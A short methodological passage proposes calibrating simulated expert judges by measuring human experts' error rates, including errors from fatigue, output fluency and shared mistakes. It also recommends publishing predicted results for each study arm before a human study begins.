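Before the human study, experts could judge a few thousand stored outputs, some twice and some late in a long session. The experimenter could measure their error rates, how much those rates depend on fatigue or on the fluency of the output, and how often two experts make the same mistake. The experimenter could then build these errors into the program to predict the result for each arm, and should publish the predictions before the study begins. If the human results differ widely from the predictions, researchers should be wary of applying results from simulated experts to real ones.
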